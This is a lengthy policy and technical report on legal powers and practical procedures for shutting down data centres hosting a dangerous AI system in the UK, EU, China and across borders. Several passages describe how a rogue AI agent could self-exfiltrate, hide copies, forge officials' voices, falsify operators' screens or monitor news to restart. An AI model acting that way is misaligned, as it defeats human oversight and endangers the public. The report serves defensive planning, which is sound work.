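Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. A power cut lasting a few hours would be over before the vote.

The Act does little to prepare anyone for an emergency cut. Part 1 requires electricity network companies, but not data centres, to cooperate in emergency planning. Data centre operators don't have to install a switch, practise using it or have someone on call at night. Ministers didn't use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so both the procedure and the threat would be unfamiliar to them. Civil servants could shorten the delay by drafting the regulations now, with blanks for the data centre's address and the operator's name.

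### Powers over electricity and networks

Section 96 of the Electricity Act lets the energy secretary direct a licensed electricity company in Great Britain to do, or not do, a particular thing, such as opening the breakers that feed one data centre. The company must obey even if the direction conflicts with its other duties, so an obligation to serve the customer, which an American utility's lawyers would ask about, would not prevent the cut. The secretary must consult the company first, but the section sets no minimum period for consultation.

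The direction must be intended to protect electricity installations or to mitigate a "civil emergency", which the Act defines as one that, in the secretary's opinion, is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The rented agent in the Brown University case had got into several utilities, so a minister could plausibly use section 96 against the building it ran in. The section would not cover an agent that only stole from hospitals. It also applies to companies that generate electricity under an exemption from licensing, so it might cover some data centres' own generators, but a site that supplies only itself could dispute this.

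The Energy Act 1976 is broader, allowing ministers to regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of fuel and electricity. A ban on using electricity would apply whether the power came from the grid, a gas turbine or a diesel generator. To use the Act's full emergency powers, the government must first make an Order in Council declaring an actual or threatened emergency that affects fuel or electricity supplies. An AI system attacking power stations could cause such an emergency, but a dangerous system that didn't threaten energy supplies would not meet this condition.

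The Electricity Supply Emergency Code is a plan for using these powers in a long shortage. Network companies divide their customers into blocks and disconnect each block in turn for about three hours, while certain essential sites stay connected. A planner could reuse the Code's communication arrangements but not its rota, which would also black out the data centre's neighbours and would restore the supply after about three hours.

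Britain has a broader law than the United States for cutting a site's network connections. Section 132 of the Communications Act lets a minister require the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a communications provider's right to operate. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to its safety or health, but the country does not have to be at war. The provider could be a carrier serving the data centre, so a direction would have to name the data centre's connections to avoid cutting off the carrier's other customers.

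If the system occupies only a few racks, police with a search warrant may be able to seize the servers as evidence of hacking or fraud. The High Court can also grant an urgent injunction without hearing the other side. Both are more precise than emergency regulations, and ministers would have to explain why neither route was adequate before using Part 2.

### What Sobel's amendment would add

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed a power designed for AI emergencies. Regulations under the Bill could let the secretary of state direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. If Parliament passed the clause, ministers would still have to make those regulations before they could use the power. Sobel's co-sponsors were seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru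 member and one independent.

To give a direction, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- There is a security or operational compromise of a computer system covered by the Bill.
- The use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

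Ministers could use the power before a catastrophe had begun, but only once the compromise existed. The definition covers "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so they could use the power against a criminal gang's AI tool as well as a system that had escaped control.

Sobel's clause is most useful for the preparation it would require. Data centres that train or run AI systems would need the technical infrastructure to carry out a shutdown, a secure channel for receiving the minister's direction, and regular emergency exercises. Before reopening after a shutdown, a site would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Ministers would also publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could help, so a council might make a shutdown system a condition of permission for a new data centre. The Civil Contingencies Act already allows ministers to order a cut, but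 it requires none of this from data centres.

An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or was about to, they or someone they appointed could close the premises, turn systems off and take any other action necessary to control the risk. These powers go further than those in the American AI Kill Switch Act, under which the government would have to go to court if a company refused to comply.

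After such an intervention, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The minister would have to report any shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange debates in both Houses. Neither safeguard would automatically delay the shutdown.

Three faults in the drafting would matter in an emergency. The first is that the clause counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The rented agent is available only to the firm that runs it, so the power probably wouldn't cover it. The definition would also have excluded OpenAI's unreleased research model in July. Deleting the definition would fix this fault.

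The offence covers breaches of the preparation rules but does not explicitly cover refusal to obey a shutdown direction, so the regulations would need to make obedience one of those rules. The duties apply only to data centre operators. A minister's engineers could enter a site and turn off its generators, but the clause would not oblige a network company to open a breaker or a supplier to close a gas valve. To compel those companies, the government would still need section 96 or emergency regulations.

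### The Bill's progress through Parliament

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel told MPs that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market and that the government could regulate the buildings because they were in Britain. His amendment was not put to a vote. MPs rejected three others and then passed the Bill without a recorded vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

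In the House of Lords, the minister pointed to a different emergency power already in the Bill, which would let ministers direct regulators and regulated companies, including large data centres, where national security was under threat. Westminster Brief records that the minister called these directions "essential last-resort levers" and gave the example of requiring an organisation to remove an intruder from its network. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in the Bill at all.

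A minister could arguably use such a direction to have an AI system switched off. If an AI agent in a regulated data centre were attacking power companies, telling the operator to cut off the tenant running it would be a technical step to protect national security. But the minister's example concerned a company defending its own network, whereas this data centre would be working normally and hosting the attacker. The government could remove the doubt by adding the shutdown of a tenant's equipment to the list of things a direction can require.

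These directions might also be less public than the ones Sobel proposed. In a letter quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister told MPs that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, with exceptions for national security.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that peers had proposed many other changes by late August. The government wanted a new power to give directions about vendors. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom regulate a data centre below the size threshold if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would judge this partly by the site's customers and its links to essential services. Her amendment would cover a small data centre where many networks meet, but probably not one that is dangerous only because of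 the model it runs.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the shutdown power in the Lords. On 3 September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that supportive peers described it as a "vital safety net". A Grand Committee doesn't hold votes and can change a bill only if nobody objects, so the government's opposition was enough to block the power at that stage.

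On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment, meant to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the detail. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a government clause from the same month would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model.

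The Bill was still not law at the end of November. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass it, and said ministers would table a further amendment about reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. The announcement's summary of the Bill included 24-hour reporting of serious attacks and higher fines, but no power to shut down AI systems.

### The government's refusal

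In September, the Cabinet Office objected mainly that a British switch can't stop computers abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quoted a blunter version, that systems built in the United States will steamroll Britain whether or not it has a switch. A cut in Britain might even do harm by switching off computers that people were using to defend themselves.

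Campaigners are worried about systems running on computers in Britain, which can include models from foreign developers. For example, a firm could run a licensed American model in a London colocation building, and cutting off the electricity there would be useful if the system had no copies elsewhere. The government's argument shows that a power to order such cuts would often be useless. That is a good reason to limit what ministers spend on it, but not to have no plan for the cases where it would work.

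A better argument for refusing is that the Civil Contingencies Act already covers the gravest cases. That is a reason to leave out a new power to give orders, but equipment, contacts and drills would still be needed. Parliament could require them without settling the argument about a kill switch, by adding them to the duties the Bill already places on large data centres.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "Power to stop" as one of ten gaps in British AI law. One of its members, Chris Bloore, had sponsored Sobel's amendment. Several of the other gaps affect whether a minister could use such a power in time: the government's access to models, the reporting of incidents, and controls on training and on the systems companies use internally. Without incident reports, a minister might not have reasonable grounds to use the power until victims complained. Controls on internal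 use would cover the unreleased models that Sobel's definition omits.

In a statement twelve days later, Andy Burnham moved partly towards the committee's position. The first of his four proposed international guardrails is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement also reported an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions whose speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The government committed itself to international standards, voluntary evaluations and better cyber defences, but didn't say who would step in at a British data centre or how.

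### The European Union

The EU has more explicit authority over AI models than Britain or the United States, but no authority to cut the electricity that models run on. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

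The Commission's AI Office first gathers evidence. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer binding commitments instead of withdrawing the model. The Act doesn't require this dialogue, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

The Act calls the measure a "request", but a company that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 30 times the largest fine for defying an emergency order under the American bill. The threat of a fine should persuade a company that wants to go on selling in Europe to comply, but it would have less effect on one that had lost control of its model and couldn't comply.

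Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't necessarily stop the computers that run it. A company could close its service to European customers and continue running the same model in Finland for customers in America. A recall goes further, since the Act's definition of a recall for AI systems includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Even then, the Commission can use Article 93 to direct only the model's provider, not a colocation operator, a utility or the owner of a gas turbine.

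The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 would be a doubtful basis for stopping an accident like the one at OpenAI. In the Brown case, the Commission could ask the original developer to withdraw its model, but the modified agent would keep running on the firm's leased hardware. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A mid-sized firm adapting a strong model would use far less than that.

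In the EU, an order to cut the power would have to come from a national government, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. Their emergency laws differ. Germany's Energy Security Act allows the government to control the distribution and use of electricity when the energy supply is in danger, so, like Britain's Energy Act, it is a poor fit for an AI emergency. If a system were spread across data centres in Dublin, Frankfurt and Amsterdam, three governments would have to act under three sets of law, preferably at the same time. The Commission could coordinate them but couldn't order the cuts itself.

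Some national energy rules may also make it physically harder to cut power to a data centre. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. This helps a country whose grid is short of capacity, but anyone cutting power to a new site would have to stop the generation or storage as well as the grid supply.

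### China

China has the clearest precedent for cutting the electricity to computers based on what they compute. In June 2021 the authorities in Sichuan province gave power companies about two days to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of specialised computers that earn digital currency by doing calculations. The authorities did not need to show that the mines endangered the grid, because the national government had already decided to suppress the industry.

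State ownership helps explain the speed. Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run the networks in nearly all of the country, and a regional state company serves western Inner Mongolia. Officials can instruct the companies through the government, through their role as owner and through the Communist Party, which appoints the companies' leaders. Control room engineers in China are much less likely than those in the United States to wait for legal advice on whether the customer might sue.

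Chinese law would also support an emergency cut. In a serious incident affecting public order, the Emergency Response Law allows the authorities to control buildings, equipment and facilities in a particular area, and supplies of fuel, gas, electricity and water. This covers the diesel and gas for on-site generators as well as the grid connection. Officials can also requisition property, which they must later return or pay for. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a region during a major public security incident.

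The government would have to classify a rogue AI system as one of the emergencies these laws cover. This would probably not be difficult, because China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, already includes AI security among the risks to prepare for. A company that disagreed would be unlikely to get a Chinese court to suspend the order in time.

If State Grid cut the supply to a data centre, backup generators could keep the computers running. China's design standard for data centres recommends about 12 hours of generator fuel at the most reliable sites. State-owned telecoms companies operate many data centres and could presumably send their own staff to shut down the generators. At a private company's site, officials would need the operator's help or the police.

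China's crackdown on cryptocurrency also shows that a banned activity can partly survive. Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021, then recovered by the end of the year as owners shipped machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China still had about a fifth of the total in early 2022, much of it presumably hidden. A copy of an AI model can be sent abroad in minutes, much faster than the months it took to move the mining machines.

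### A system hosted in another country

A government may have authority over a company that owns computers abroad, even though it has no legal authority to open a breaker there. An American judge can order an American cloud company to stop servers it controls in London. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Chi Onwurah pointed out during the Commons debate that American law can already compel such companies to hand over data they hold in Britain, and that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market. Britain has much less influence of this kind over sites in the United States. When the American government ordered Anthropic in June to restrict its models, British users lost access within hours, and the British government had no equivalent order it could issue.

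Britain's October clause is an attempt to gain some influence through market access. It would probably work best on a slow or uncooperative company, because a company facing an emergency it couldn't control would need practical help more than a threat of sanctions. A government that often threatened to restrict access to its market could also lose access to models it needed for its own defence. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

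Governments can also block traffic from a foreign site. China's rules on generative AI let its internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply, and a British minister could try something similar under section 132. This would separate an agent's programs in Britain from a model running abroad, but the foreign computers would stay on and the agent could connect through a third country. If the model ran in one of the big American clouds, a broad block would also cut off hospitals, banks and government departments that used the same provider.

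If a British planner traced the system to a data centre in Virginia, the best step would be to telephone the American government. Formal requests for legal help are far too slow. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members include Britain, the United States and most of Europe but not China, has a faster network of national contacts, available at any hour. They can help to preserve data and find suspects, but the convention doesn't oblige any country to switch off a data centre at another's request.

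The host government may refuse the request or want to investigate first. It will have to justify the loss to its own companies, using evidence that a foreign intelligence service may not want to share. It may also suspect the requesting state's motives, because shutting down a rival's largest AI site would benefit that state commercially and militarily even if there were no emergency.

Sabotaging or hacking a site's power supply without the host country's consent would be a last resort with serious risks. A state can plead necessity under international law only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial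 waters, to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. An attack on a data centre would be much harder to justify if the site were on another country's soil and shared a grid with its hospitals. If the host had nuclear weapons, it might also mistake the attack for the start of a war.

Governments could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance who receives an urgent request, what evidence it must contain, and whether the host will disconnect a site's network while it investigates. Disconnecting the network is easy to reverse, so a host might do this on weaker evidence than it would need for a power cut. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office announcement don't yet include a duty to stop a dangerous system at another country's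 request.

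## Carrying out the cut, step by step, and how long it takes

A lawful order switches nothing off until people reach the right controls and use them in the right order. The best-documented example comes from a fire. On the night of 10 March 2021, a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French company OVH caught fire, and firefighters needed the electricity off before they could use large amounts of water. France's investigator of industrial accidents later published a timeline in BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022):

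| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm |
| 00:52 | Firefighters alert the local network company |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the power |
| 01:13 | OVH staff shut off backup power in the burning building |
| 01:28 | OVH staff shut off backup power in three other buildings |
| 01:50 | Network company disconnects the grid supply |
| 02:14 | Burning building still has current |
| 02:30 | Investigators' estimate of when the site became electrically safe |
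| 03:28 | No current anywhere on the site |

The OVH site became safe 92 minutes after the order, although everybody knew the address, nobody disputed the order and the owner's staff were helping. The network company's crew arrived 35 minutes after the alert but couldn't work at the on-site substations because they were too close to the fire, so the company cut the supply remotely at a substation further upstream. The site had no main switch within easy reach. Its generators would have started automatically, so staff had to disable them first. Nobody had a firm figure for the batteries, which lasted roughly 20 minutes after the other supplies had gone.

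A site that isn't on fire should be quicker to switch off than the Strasbourg data centre was. But an AI emergency would add three stages that the Strasbourg shutdown didn't involve: finding the site, deciding to act and getting authority.

### The sequence

| Step | Who acts | What they need | Common delay | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the incident | Investigators, the AI developer | Evidence the system can't edit, and a building and rack | Several companies hold the records | New evidence points to another building |
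| 2. Decide | A minister, agency head or the operator's duty manager | A list of who depends on the site | Officials disagree about whether control is lost | The deadline passes with no decision |
| 3. Issue and authenticate the order | The official and government lawyers | A legal basis and a precise list of equipment | The recipient's lawyers have questions | The recipient can't confirm who sent it |
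| 4. Reach the operator | A government duty officer | A night-time number that works | Nobody with authority answers | Nobody repeats the order back |
| 5. Isolate the network and save evidence | The operator, internet carriers | A list of every cable and radio link | A link that isn't on the list | Traffic continues |
| 6. Warn the grid operator | The network company's control room | The load in megawatts and the planned time | A very large load has to come off in stages | The grid operator asks for a postponement |
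| 7. Disable the generators | Site electricians or the power contractor | Access to every engine | Dozens of engines | An engine starts when the grid supply stops |
| 8. Open the supply | The operator or the network company | The location of every incoming line | A second line from another substation | One line is still live |
| 9. Disconnect the batteries or let them run down | Site electricians | Access to the breakers after the UPS | Batteries last longer at light load | Server fans keep turning |
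| 10. Verify | An engineer independent of the operator | Meters inside the building, and entry to it | The only meter is on the grid side | Two measurements disagree |
| 11. Hold the site off | Police and a named official | Padlocks, seals and guards | Customers press for an early restart | The load rises again |

Some steps can overlap. For example, one team can warn the grid operator while another disables the generators. But step 7 has to come before step 8, because generators set to automatic will start within seconds of losing grid power.

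### Giving an order that people can trust

Power companies already have a routine for urgent orders to disconnect customers. In parts of the central United States, grid operators send these orders through an electronic system that sounds an alert and requires confirmation, according to MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*. The industry calls this exchange three-way communication. The sender gives the instruction, the recipient repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct.

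In Texas, an order goes from ERCOT to a transmission operator and then to the local utility. The Public Utility Commission of Texas says each must follow load-shedding instructions from the one above. ERCOT's *Emergency Operations* (2022) also allows it to give instructions by voice in a declared emergency. In Britain, the government's *ESEC guidance* (2026) leaves sudden shortages to the National Energy System Operator, which instructs the companies that own the local wires.

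An order to cut off a data centre should start at the top of this chain, because control room engineers already act on instructions from there. The order would have to name one site and list all its incoming lines, whereas load-shedding instructions normally specify an amount of electricity and let the local company choose which customers to cut off.

Repeating an order back catches misunderstandings but doesn't prove who is calling. An AI system can imitate an official's voice, and either a forged order or a forged cancellation could do great harm. The recipient should hang up, call a number agreed beforehand and get confirmation from a second official, which might take ten minutes.

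These checks have to happen before anyone starts switching. When a British working group revised the load-shedding rules in 2023, several network companies said their systems couldn't cancel a disconnection once it was under way, according to National Grid ESO's *Final Modification Report GC0162* (2023). They were describing the disconnection of many customers in sequence, but opening a single breaker would also leave no time to cancel.

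### Saving evidence before the power goes

Besides preventing further copying, isolating the network first gives investigators some time to save what a power cut would destroy.

A computer's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes. For an AI agent, that memory may contain its instructions, recent messages, passwords in use and a list of open connections. That list could be the only record of where the agent sent copies of itself. The weights survive on disk, but if the disks are encrypted and the only available key was in memory, nobody will be able to read them. Investigators would want the weights to test the model and recognise copies elsewhere.

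Copying a server's two terabytes of memory takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Investigators could copy the memory of the few racks running the rented agent in the Brown University case, with each server writing to its own drive. A 100 MW site might have 8,000 such servers, so they would have to copy a sample and lose the memory of the rest. The drives must stay disconnected from any network, since they may hold another working copy of the model.

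The copying needs a time limit, after which somebody cuts the power even if it hasn't finished. An agent that controls a server's operating system could falsify what the copying software records, so the result is useful evidence but not proof. The operator should skip the copying if the system is still hurting people through a connection that nobody can close, or has got into the controls for the building's switchgear.

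### Generators and emergency power-off buttons

A backup generator's control panel usually has a switch with off, manual and automatic settings. To disable the generator, someone has to turn the switch from automatic to off or press the emergency stop, which normally keeps the engine from restarting until a person resets it.

If a pair of electricians needs two minutes per engine, including the walk between engines, they would take an hour and 42 minutes to disable the 51 diesels at the Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia. The 238 diesels that Epoch AI found in plans for one Project Rainier data centre would take them nearly eight hours. Ten pairs would need about 10 minutes at the Vantage site and 48 minutes at the Rainier one. Many sites also have a central controller that can stop every engine at once, but it is a computer, and if the AI system may have got into it, the electricians still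 have to visit each engine.

Some computer rooms have a much faster control. An emergency power-off button, usually under a cover near the exit, trips the breakers that feed the room. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters from electric shock. The American National Electrical Code's rules for computer rooms call for a control that disconnects the computers, the cooling and the batteries of any UPS in the room. Pressing the button therefore cuts all power to the room within seconds.

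A planner can't count on a data centre having emergency power-off buttons. Designers can avoid the requirement to install them by following the electrical code's ordinary wiring rules, and the code exempts certain critical facilities with trained staff always present. Many operators dislike the buttons because pressing one by mistake shuts down the whole room. The Strasbourg firefighters said that OVH's building lacked a full emergency power cut-out, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud is the damp inverter the smoking gun* (2022). A large campus that does have buttons may need one person in each of dozens of rooms to press them.

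Where there is no button, electricians can open the breakers between the UPS and the racks by hand. If they can't reach the breakers, the racks stay powered until the batteries run down.

### Three routes and a time budget

The table compares a facility-level shutdown by a willing operator, entry by officials against the operator's wishes, and grid disconnection from outside. Figures in bold come from real events or rules, and the rest are assumptions. The warning to the grid operator happens at the same time as the other steps.

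| Step | Fast: the operator helps | Middling: officials go in | Slow: cut from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm and locate | **30 minutes** | 12 hours | **9 days** |
| Decide | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Issue and authenticate the order | 10 minutes | 6 hours | **1 day** |
| Reach whoever has the controls | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Isolate the network | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
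| Save evidence and disable generators | **30 minutes** | 3 hours | Not possible |
| Open the supply | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | **5 minutes** |
| Wait for batteries or fuel to run out | None | **20 minutes** | 48 hours |
| Verify | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| **Total** | **2 hours** | **29½ hours** | **13½ days** |

The 30 minutes for confirming an incident is OpenAI's time limit for identifying a false alarm. The nine days are OpenAI's delay in July 2026, counted from the start of the attack on Hugging Face. After the order, OVH's staff took 30 minutes to disable the backup power in four buildings.

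The one day allowed for a court order is based on the Coreflood case of 2011, in which a judge acted within about a day of the government's application. Some takedowns take much longer. Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, another network of hijacked computers, on 9 February 2011, and seized its control servers from American hosting companies on 16 March. Microsoft spent part of those five weeks preparing simultaneous seizures in several cities, which a government would also need if an AI system were running in more than one place.

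The five minutes for cutting the supply from outside the data centre is a British limit. National Grid ESO explained that a local network company must start disconnecting customers within two minutes of an instruction and remove the first 20% of demand within five. A high-voltage circuit breaker typically interrupts the current in less than a tenth of a second. Most of the time goes on finding the system, deciding and getting authority, which take 22 of the 29½ hours in the middling case and 11 of the 13½ days in the slow case. Faster switchgear would therefore make almost no difference, but a draft order and an agreed decision-maker could save most of a day.

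Even in the fast case, the operator isolates the network only 70 minutes after the alarm. By then, a one-terabyte model could have sent out five copies of itself over a ten-gigabit connection. Disconnecting the suspect machines as soon as the alarm sounds would shorten the exposure to perhaps ten minutes, but it would also interrupt customers' service whenever the alarm is false.

**If the operator cooperates**, the best route is to have its staff make the cut. They know the switchgear, can turn off a single tenant and can confirm from inside that the power is off. Officials should still send their own engineer to watch, because the AI system may have falsified what the staff see on their screens.

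**Officials go in.** Police can enter the building but can't safely operate a high-voltage switchboard, so they need an electrician with the site's wiring diagram and preferably someone from the contractor that maintains the generators. Once inside, the team first keeps the operator's staff away from the network and power controls so that they can't reverse a step already taken. The 20 minutes for batteries assumes that the team can't identify the breakers after the UPS and has to wait, as the firefighters did in Strasbourg.

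**Cutting the power from outside the site** needs the fewest people but gives the poorest result at most sites. The generators start, investigators save no evidence, and the AI system may notice the loss of grid power with two days of electricity left in which to respond, or more if police don't stop every fuel delivery. Sites without backup power for their AI chips, such as Microsoft's near Atlanta, are the exception. In Strasbourg, the remote disconnection worked because OVH's staff had already disabled the backup power. A planner with even one willing person inside would do better to follow the same order, disabling the backup power before cutting the grid supply.

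### Checking that the site is off

The easiest measurement to get is the power the site draws from the grid. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) allow the grid operator to require fast recorders at any site with a peak load of 75 MW or more. These take at least 30 readings a second and could show exactly when the grid supply stopped. But the company that holds the readings has seven days to hand them over after a request, so a planner would have to arrange live access in advance. The readings also wouldn't show whether the site's backup generators had taken over.

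Barnett and colleagues suggest satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to verify that a chip factory has shut down. At a data centre, heat is a better sign than grid power because it doesn't depend on the source of the electricity. Computers turn nearly all the power they use into heat, so a 100 MW site must remove about 100 MW of heat. After a successful cut, the cooling fans stop and the exhaust air cools. An infrared camera on a drone could show this for a whole hall, though the building stays warm for a while. If the fans stop while the generators keep running, the cooling may have failed with the computers still on.

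None of these methods can detect a few servers that are still running. If lighting, security and fire protection legitimately use 300 kW, 25 eight-chip servers running at full power could go unnoticed in the site's total consumption. Inspectors have to go inside, check that the breakers are open, test the circuits for voltage and walk along every row listening for fans. They should also look for empty spaces where servers used to be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes having inspectors count the chips and using cameras to check whether any leave the building. The proposal was designed for treaties, but the same method works after an emergency cut and, according to the paper, needs no new technology.

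It is reasonable to declare a site off once a meter that doesn't use the site's network reads zero on the computers' side of the UPS and someone has physically inspected the site.

### Holding the site off and restarting it

Someone can close an open breaker remotely, so engineers should disable the remote control and padlock each breaker open. Electricians routinely do this to protect people working on a circuit. In an emergency cut, a government official should hold one key and the site's electrician another. To keep the generators from starting, engineers should also close their fuel valves and disconnect their starter batteries.

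Firefighters have already kept a large cloud company's site off in this way. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an Amazon data centre and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the site's power and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* reported that the objects hit at about 4:30 pm local time and that Amazon was still waiting for permission to restore the power at 9:41 pm. An AI company might well dispute that the danger was real, which nobody did in this case.

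Gruetzemacher argues that officials should keep each measure against a hostile system in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because restarting too early returns everyone to the original situation. A program left on an ordinary device could monitor the news for signs that the authorities were easing restrictions, then reassemble the model from pieces hidden on other machines. Officials should therefore avoid announcing the restart time and keep watching for activity elsewhere after the power returns.

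Before restoring power to the affected machines, the official in charge should be satisfied that:

- Investigators have copied or removed every disk that could hold the weights, the agent's programs or its stored instructions.
- Technicians have replaced the software on each machine from a trusted source, including the small built-in programs that run before the operating system.
- The operator and its customers have cancelled every password and account that the agent could have used.
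- Investigators have found no sign of the system running elsewhere for an agreed period.
- The grid operator has accepted a time and a rate for the load to return.
- Somebody has tested that staff can cut the power and the network again within minutes.

Someone who doesn't work for the operator should check each item. Other tenants shouldn't have to wait for all of this. If engineers can show that a bank's racks are separate from the agent's, the bank can get its power back as soon as the breakers feeding the suspect racks are locked.

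Operators should restore power one room at a time. In May 2017, British Airways lost power at a data centre near Heathrow, and its parent company said the uncontrolled return of power had damaged equipment. After the Strasbourg fire, OVH planned to restore two of the surviving buildings after five days and the third after nine, Data Center Knowledge reported. Those delays were for damage and safety checks. Searching thousands of servers for hidden copies of a hostile system could take longer.

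Gruetzemacher recommends that AI data centres restart in a safe mode for diagnosis. This could mean starting a few machines with no network connection and no access to the old weights, then adding more as each group passes inspection. Power readings are little help in checking what the machines are doing at this stage. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell from power consumption what chips are computing when the owner is trying to hide it, and a rogue system would also have reason to hide it.

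They consider a limit on network speed more promising. A group of chips with only a slow outside connection can still answer written questions, but can't usefully join a large training run elsewhere. The same limit would make it harder for a surviving system to escape. At ten megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model out of the building would take more than nine days, long enough for staff to notice the traffic and cut the connection.

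If investigators still can't rule out a hidden copy, the operator can replace the hardware. Gruetzemacher thinks this would give almost complete confidence that no copy remains, but doubts that anyone would do it on a large scale unless the damage had been close to existential. For the rented agent's few racks, replacement might cost less than keeping the rest of the building offline.

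## Keeping the grid stable when a large data centre is switched off

Disconnecting a gigawatt of load without warning can harm other electricity customers, even if the cut stops the right computers. Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large customer disconnects, they briefly keep producing the old amount, and the surplus energy speeds up their turbines and generators. The grid's frequency depends on how fast those machines turn, so it rises above its normal value of 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe or 60 Hz in North America.

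Voltage rises too, mostly near the site. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, attributes this in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* to less power flowing through the system. Lines lose some voltage when they carry heavy currents, and utilities compensate with capacitor banks. If the load suddenly disconnects, the capacitors keep raising the voltage.

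### How fast the frequency rises

The energy stored in a spinning machine increases with the square of its speed, so speeding it up by 1% takes about 2% more energy. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the first moments after a loss:

initial rise per second = normal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid holds 120 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy, close to the minimum that Britain's operator has used in recent years, and loses 1 GW of load:

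50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 120) = 0.21 Hz per second

British rules normally require the frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz. If nothing responded, the frequency would pass that limit in 2.4 seconds. But turbines throttle back automatically, and large batteries under contract to the grid operator can respond within about a second.

The speed of the frequency change also matters. Many small British generators disconnect automatically if the frequency changes by more than 1 Hz per second for half a second, because such a fast change can mean they have become separated from the main grid. On the example grid, that would take a sudden loss of 4.8 GW, and a smaller loss would already reach the 0.5 Hz limit.

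The Eastern Interconnection, the power network that serves most of eastern North America, has far more turbines to absorb the surplus. The table represents it with a rough assumption of ten times as much stored energy.

| Load lost at once | 50 Hz grid, 120 GW-seconds | 60 Hz grid, 1,200 GW-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.02 Hz per second | 0.0025 Hz per second |
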